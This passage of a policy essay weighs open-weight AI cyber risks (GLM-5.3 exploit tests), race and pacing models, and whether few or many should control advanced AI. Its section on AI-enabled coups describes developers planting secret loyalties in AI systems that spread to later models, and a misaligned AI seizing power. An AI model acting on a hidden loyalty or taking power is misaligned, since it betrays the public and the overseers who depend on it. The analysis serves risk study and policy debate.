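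But the effect was modest, since the model still solved about four out of five problems on a hacking test. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, and a company can't remove that ability without ruining the product. The method may work better in biology, where dangerous details are easier to separate from everyday uses, though it would also make the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

Z.ai had gone the other way. Axios reports that the company deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments.

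### The argument over GLM-5.3

Anthropic's September report described GLM-5.3 as evidence that Mythos-level hacking had spread. In one test, models tried to build complete attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

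Fasano and colleagues also gave a smaller version of the model public information about two known flaws. The smaller model combined the flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they accepted that it can help defenders too.

Some readers were sceptical. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, pointed to the heavy computing that the full model needs and to Anthropic's commercial interest. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, but the hardware objection is weaker, because one good server can hold GLM-5.3's 320 billion weights, which take up about 160 gigabytes at four bits each. Kimi K3 needs nearly nine times as much space.

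Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 was about as capable, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. The PHP flaws and a run of other serious disclosures followed in October.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was no longer sure "fine" was the right word, and expected an expensive period of adjustment. Lambert also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use one of the Firefox attacks, for example, a criminal still has to set up a website and get people to visit it.

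Anthropic's tests measured what GLM-5.3 can do, not how much harm it has done. The autumn's attackers mostly exploited leaked passwords and badly configured systems, so they didn't need a model that can build complex attacks. But criminals may take more than a few months to adopt new tools, so the quiet first month is weak evidence about the first year.

Now that GLM-5.3 has been released, keeping Mythos Preview from the public does little to delay people who can run GLM-5.3. Withholding newer models, which score 11 points higher on Epoch's index, might still delay them.

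### Using the lag to adapt

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that society should treat the lag as time to adapt. In her view, once a frontier model has a new ability, falling costs will put it within many people's reach, and preventing that forever would take ever more intrusive controls. She calls the lag an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments and companies to use it to build defences. AISI similarly describes the lag in cybersecurity as time for defenders to prepare.

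Whether the lag is long enough depends on what defenders have to do. Software organisations take 63 days on average to fix a flaw. The overall lag of 93 days would leave defenders only a month to find the flaw and write the patch, while a six-month lag in cybersecurity would leave them about four months. Neither lag would have been long enough to develop the first Covid-19 vaccines, and replacing the ventilation in a country's hospitals would take many years.

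The buffer also helps only people who have the better model or get protection from someone who does, which is the main objection to selective access. According to Mediafax, the Glasswing firms included Apple, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, with JPMorganChase as the only bank, and Chinese firms could not join. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that advanced defensive tools should also be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams.

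Governments can shut out defenders as well. In June, the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) describes the opening this gave Chinese rivals. Restrictions can therefore speed up the search for substitutes. This can also happen in Commey's model, because groups that value access more put more effort into getting it, which raises their λ.

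Still, giving everyone the model on the same day may not help the defenders with the fewest resources. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence built against one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, answers that hospitals cannot change as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can switch tactics in a week. A hospital with no security staff would gain little from the model weights, but it may gain more from automatic updates by firms with early access.

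To deal with its own old software and weak passwords, the hospital needs affordable help from people or services that already have the model, so it depends on whoever decides who gets access. Gold Eagle, a US government scheme from July 2026, tries to close part of this gap by collecting and checking flaws that people find with AI, then passing them to defenders of government systems and critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the scheme's launch announcement included no figures for how quickly anyone fixes the flaws.

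## Is it safer for few or many to control the most advanced AI?

The fewer groups control the most advanced AI, the more everyone else depends on them. A hospital that relies on another organisation's AI, for example, is safe only while that organisation and the government that regulates it are willing to help. But each extra developer could also cut corners, lose control of a system or ignore a pause. Much of this argument concerns future AI that could do most of the work people do, so there is little direct evidence, and people argue from mathematical models, history and expert judgment.

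### Why rulers need other people

Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. Leaders have to convince these people that the work is at least acceptable, but a leader with an AI workforce might not have to convince anyone.

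Suppose a coup needs the help of 100 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody raises it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to about 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a plotter would want to replace people with AI even if the AI were no better at the job.

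Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three dangers in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). A leader could have AI systems openly loyal to that leader alone. A developer could give its AI a secret loyalty that buyers can't detect. Or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities that help with a coup, such as hacking and military planning. 80,000 Hours adds that an AI with a secret loyalty might pass it on to the next models it helps to build, until armies and ministries are using models with that loyalty. It also notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country, because the rest of the army stayed out.

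Replacing soldiers with AI could also make a coup harder. Copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so if one copy refuses an illegal order, the others probably will too. A plotter can look for the few officers willing to help, but can't do this with a million identical copies. But anyone who can retrain the model can change every copy at once, so 80,000 Hours recommends training AI to follow the law, checking it for secret loyalties and protecting it from tampering.

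Advanced AI could also make it easier for a group that already has power to keep it. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people do more work and pay more tax. That reason disappears if AI companies provide most of the revenue. Strikes would no longer hurt a ruler who doesn't need workers, and AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death.

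Economic growth could concentrate power without a coup. Suppose one country produces 10% of the world's output and uses AI to grow by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would produce half of the world's output after about 9 years and 99% after about 29. But if the other countries got equally good AI after five years and then grew just as fast, the first country's share would stop at about 26%. In this example, wider access reduces the risk even if it comes five years late.

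All of this is speculative. Mature democracies have almost never had coups, and most powerful people have good reasons to stop a rival from taking all the power. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI may not give anyone a lasting lead, and that the measures it suggests could backfire. For instance, closer government supervision of AI companies makes it harder for a company to stage a coup but easier for officials to do so.

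A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human takeover would make an AI takeover more likely, not less, as some people hope. People who seize power with AI have to trust it with weapons and institutions, and they can't easily ask others to supervise it because those people might stop the coup. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Depending on a few developers can cause trouble even when nobody is trying to seize power. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide, so Americans lost access too. The models did not return until July 1.

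For 19 days, one government decision and one company's response to it determined whether anyone could use these models. People running an open model on their own machines could keep working. But if a model turned out to be dangerous, officials would want the same power to withdraw it, and they couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded. The June withdrawal therefore supports having alternatives to any one model, and clear rules about when a government may withdraw one, more strongly than it supports publishing the weights of every model.

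### Spreading defences instead of weapons

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a way to avoid choosing between one powerful controller and a dangerous free-for-all. In the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software, vaccines and clean indoor air. People who can protect themselves cheaply have less need of a strong authority and are harder for a would-be ruler to dominate.

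Spreading AI's defensive abilities without its offensive ones would reduce both misuse and concentration of power, which few other proposals do. But one AI model can often help with both defence and attack, so a developer can't release only the defensive abilities. Governments can still distribute defensive products that AI helps to design. For example, a country can give everyone automatic software updates and good air filters without giving everyone the model that helped to design them.

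### A race to finish first

The best-known model of the opposite danger, that competition makes developers careless, comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score wins:

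score = c − s

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The drawback is an extra chance ε of disaster if it wins, which with n equal teams happens 1/n of the time. The teams stop cutting safety when these balance:

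s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

In this model, the chance of disaster rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them. It falls when ability matters more to winning, because teams then gain less by skimping on safety.

If every team's ability is public, the danger comes from close contests. Suppose the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its safety level Δ below the leader's. That is worthwhile unless the leader has already cut its own safety to Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so the leader makes that cut. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

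With μ set at 4, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 8% | 33% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's ability | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but halving the enmity between them can more than offset this. When all teams' abilities are public, two bitter rivals cause a disaster 23% of the time and five milder rivals 27%. When no team knows any team's ability, including its own, five milder rivals are as safe as two bitter ones.

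More teams can even lower the risk when each knows only its own ability. In that case, weak teams take the biggest risks, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. If μ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. If μ is 2, the same change raises it from 19% to 44%.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams would usually make the race safer, as would building trust between them. But their model can't be used to compare the risk of rushed development with the risk of tyranny, because it counts a safe win as a success whatever the winner then does with the AI. It also assumes that one team ends up with the decisive AI, however many teams race. Having many developers during a race does not guarantee that many people will share control afterwards.

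The race model is about developers, so it doesn't apply directly to users, who don't add teams to the race by using a hosted AI model. Open weights might add a few teams, because smaller laboratories can build on a published model, but the cost of training still keeps most of these laboratories out.

### When rivals agree to slow down

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others choose. Real companies release new AI models every few months and watch one another closely, so they can respond to each other. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics feared that government involvement would mainly protect the existing companies from competition.

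*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In its model, each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", advancing together only as fast as safety research does.

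A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. When the yearly rate of disaster λ is the same however far the firms are ahead of safety, there are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting cooperation fails, because either firm does better by racing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
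- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not.

The first cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together. They give up that growth only if the risk of losing everything is larger.

Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year. If safety advances at 80% of the maximum speed, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 4%, because pacing slows the firms' growth less. Faster safety research can therefore make firms more willing to wait for it.

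High danger encourages restraint in this model, but with the original cutoffs, two firms would still race at a disaster rate of 4% a year, which adds up to a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. They would race because Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits. If the firms also cared about everyone else's losses, they would start to cooperate at a lower level of risk.

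In the middle case, both firms usually prefer pacing, but each will slow down only if it believes the other will too. Secrecy undermines that trust. Laboratories use new models internally before the public sees them, so a firm could race for months before its rival noticed. With the original numbers, a 15% discount rate and a disaster rate of 6%, the firms can sustain pacing if models stay hidden for no more than about two years. At a disaster rate of 5.5%, the limit falls to about one year.

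This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that more information usually increases the danger. In their model, teams can use information only to judge how much safety to sacrifice, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to detect cheating and respond. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits companies that compete for years, but Armstrong and colleagues' model may better fit the last weeks of a race, if one more step could give the winner a lead nobody can overcome.

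Fudenberg and Koh recommend that firms commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. Firms could do this without publishing model weights or giving the public access. Wider knowledge of firms' progress may therefore reduce risk even when wider access to their models would not.

The model includes only two firms, so it can't show how a third would change the result. More developers would probably make a pause harder, since each has to trust all the others. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* makes a similar point about *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop. In one ending, the leading developers slow down, but the story leaves out what happens to open models meanwhile.

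If open models are six months behind and keep improving at the same speed, they will catch up after the leading developers pause for six months. They might take longer, because some open-model developers learn from the leaders' models and would have less to copy. But a long pause needs to cover every developer that could reach the frontier, or at least the chips those developers would need.

### AI that can increase its own power

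Some people defend wide access to AI with an argument also used for private gun ownership, that armed citizens can't defeat an army but can make oppression harder. The comparison depends on each person's weapon having limited power, so that many people with weak weapons can balance a few with strong ones.

*The dangers of AGI* compares today's language models to machine guns, which fit into existing ideas about war, and artificial general intelligence (AI able to do nearly any mental work) to the atom bomb, which changed relations between states. One reason to spread such AI widely is to keep a few people from controlling most of the economy, but the comparison with weapons is a reason to restrict it.

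An AI that can invent new weapons or build better AI would become more powerful after its owner received it. If two people started with identical systems, one could soon have a far stronger system by taking risks that the other refused. Whoever attacked first might then win, so giving more people this kind of AI could reward the most ruthless among them.

Defenders would also have to be ready for every new kind of weapon. Suppose 20 kinds become possible, and for each there is a 95% chance that a defence is ready in time. If these chances are independent, there is only about a 36% chance that all 20 defences will be ready. Preventing people from building these weapons would instead take the kind of intrusive surveillance that Bostrom considered. That would give enormous power to the people who ran it, so wide distribution of AI could lead to the concentration of power it was meant to prevent.

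The argument doesn't apply to today's open models, which can't do these things by themselves. Someone can consistently support publishing the weights of current models and oppose publishing those of a system that can improve itself without human help. But it is hard to recognise that a system has gained this ability before its weights are published, and nobody can reverse the release.

One reply is that defenders' technology improves too. An AI that could overpower today's world might not be able to overpower one in which everyone else has AI nearly as good. Many capable defenders may also notice a new threat sooner than a single government would. This argument is plausible for software, but less so for biological weapons, because defences against them take much longer to build.

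Another reply is that concentrated power is the more certain danger. Nobody knows whether cheap weapons of mass destruction are possible, but many rulers have abused unchecked power. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. Accepting a known danger to avoid a hypothetical one may be a mistake, unless the hypothetical one could kill everybody.

Supporters of concentration sometimes answer that past rulers were cruel largely because they were afraid or wanted other people's land and labour. They argue that a ruler with secure power and a loyal, honest AI would have neither motive and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. But nobody has tested this, and some people are cruel without any practical reason. A comfortable ruler may also never feel a need to improve, or may tell the AI to stop giving unwelcome advice.

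A few actors may not be able to keep control of the most advanced AI without force. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* starts from the worry that AI could make very destructive weapons cheap. Because training costs keep falling, the first holders of such AI could keep control only by indefinitely stopping everyone else from building it. The alternative is to use the time before others catch up to prepare for wider access, a period Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

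### What nuclear weapons can and can't teach

Political scientists had a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Kenneth Waltz argued that a slow spread to more states might make the world safer, because no government would risk a war that could destroy its own cities. Scott Sagan replied that the organisations that control the weapons make mistakes. Officers may favour striking first, a poor country may leave its missiles unprotected, and each new arsenal can have accidents.

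No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although nine now have them. This somewhat supports Waltz, but there have been several near misses, and a few decades is too short a time to rule out a small yearly risk.

Waltz's argument for the slow spread of nuclear weapons works less well for AI. Deterrence works only if the victim knows whom to punish and the attacker has something to lose. Both are true when the attacker is a state with a missile base, but neither may be true when it is a hacker or a small group with a virus. Waltz was also writing about governments that had to make or obtain scarce material, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. AI could also do things that a nuclear weapon can't, such as design a better version of itself, run a factory or replace a police force.

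Sagan's half of the argument applies better to AI. AI companies are organisations too, and they work under pressure with systems they don't fully understand. If each has an independent chance of a serious accident, more companies mean more accidents. They may even make mistakes more easily than an army does, because governments have spent decades developing safeguards for nuclear weapons and much less time on safeguards for AI.

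### Does sharing AI share control of it?

Even if a billion people use a hosted model, the developer still decides how to train it, what it refuses to do and when to withdraw it. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that a small group would likewise control the training of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, even if it were meant to protect democracy. The essay suggests laws that would open the training process to public inspection, but argues that probably no one knows how to make them work.

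Wide use of an AI can even add to its developer's power. If most people ask the same AI about politics, a small bias in its answers could influence an election. 80,000 Hours imagines a merger that would give one company most of a country's AI computing power. Citizens ask their AI assistants whether the merger is a good idea, and the assistants, which run on the merging companies' models, persuade them that it is.

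Releasing a model's weights gives more people control over it, but it doesn't give them more computing power. Even if everyone had the same model, the five American companies with 71% of the world's AI computing power could together run about 2.4 times as much AI work as everyone else combined. For tasks that take millions of AI workers, that advantage matters more than who has the weights.

Open weights therefore reduce the danger from some kinds of power more than from others. A newspaper can use a modest open model to search government records, and an opposition party can use one that the government can't monitor. Neither needs as many chips as the government has. But an open model on a few computers would do little against an automated army or a company that carries out most of the world's research.

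A government that wanted to share control could spread computing power as well as models. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States. For AI too dangerous to release, it suggests giving several independent bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors, access to the same abilities the developer has. A few institutions that can check one another may provide much of the protection of wide distribution while giving far fewer people the chance to misuse the AI. But they would have to be independent in practice and able to refuse a government's request.

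### Do open models make loss of control more likely?

A badly aligned open model is harder to correct than a hosted one, because nobody can shut down every copy.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, argues that open models add only a limited risk of an AI takeover. Nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, so the large companies can't claim to have the problem under control. If they solve it, their models will be about six months ahead of the best open ones. The aligned models could warn people about the danger and help them prepare, and would still be stronger when a dangerous open model appeared.

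The argument depends on the leading models being aligned, their owners using them to protect others, and their lead lasting. If AI starts to speed up AI research, a six-month lead could become a much larger difference in ability. That would help the leading models contain a dangerous open model, but it would also make it easier for the leading company or government to dominate everyone else.

The number of developers probably affects how often people lose control of an AI and how bad the result is. With ten developers instead of one, there are more chances for someone to make a serious mistake, but the other nine have strong systems that could help contain it. If there is only one developer, nobody else may be able to respond. Having more developers adds little protection if they all use the same methods and their systems fail in the same way.

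### How experts rate the dangers

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. In late 2025, the experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

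These were the average answers for four of the risks, with 95% ranges:

| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The ranges overlap so much that the ranking means little. They also describe only the uncertainty in the experts' average answer, so the true risks could lie far outside them. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose their three main concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation and 21.6% included dangerous capabilities.

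The figures are high partly because the definition of catastrophe is broad. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count, as would a pandemic that killed millions. The power centralisation category included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so the 18% is not the chance of a coup. We also can't add the figures together, because one event could belong to several categories.

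Still, the experts saw concentration of power as a real risk alongside dangerous AI. They expected safety measures to reduce the risk from racing by more than half, but the risk from concentration of power by only about 40%. One expert explained that the companies that build AI are also the best placed to profit from it, which keeps adding to their power.

If the experts are right, governments may find it easier to make several developers behave safely than to restrain a single developer that has already won. But the survey didn't ask about the number of developers, and the experts may have had different safety measures in mind.
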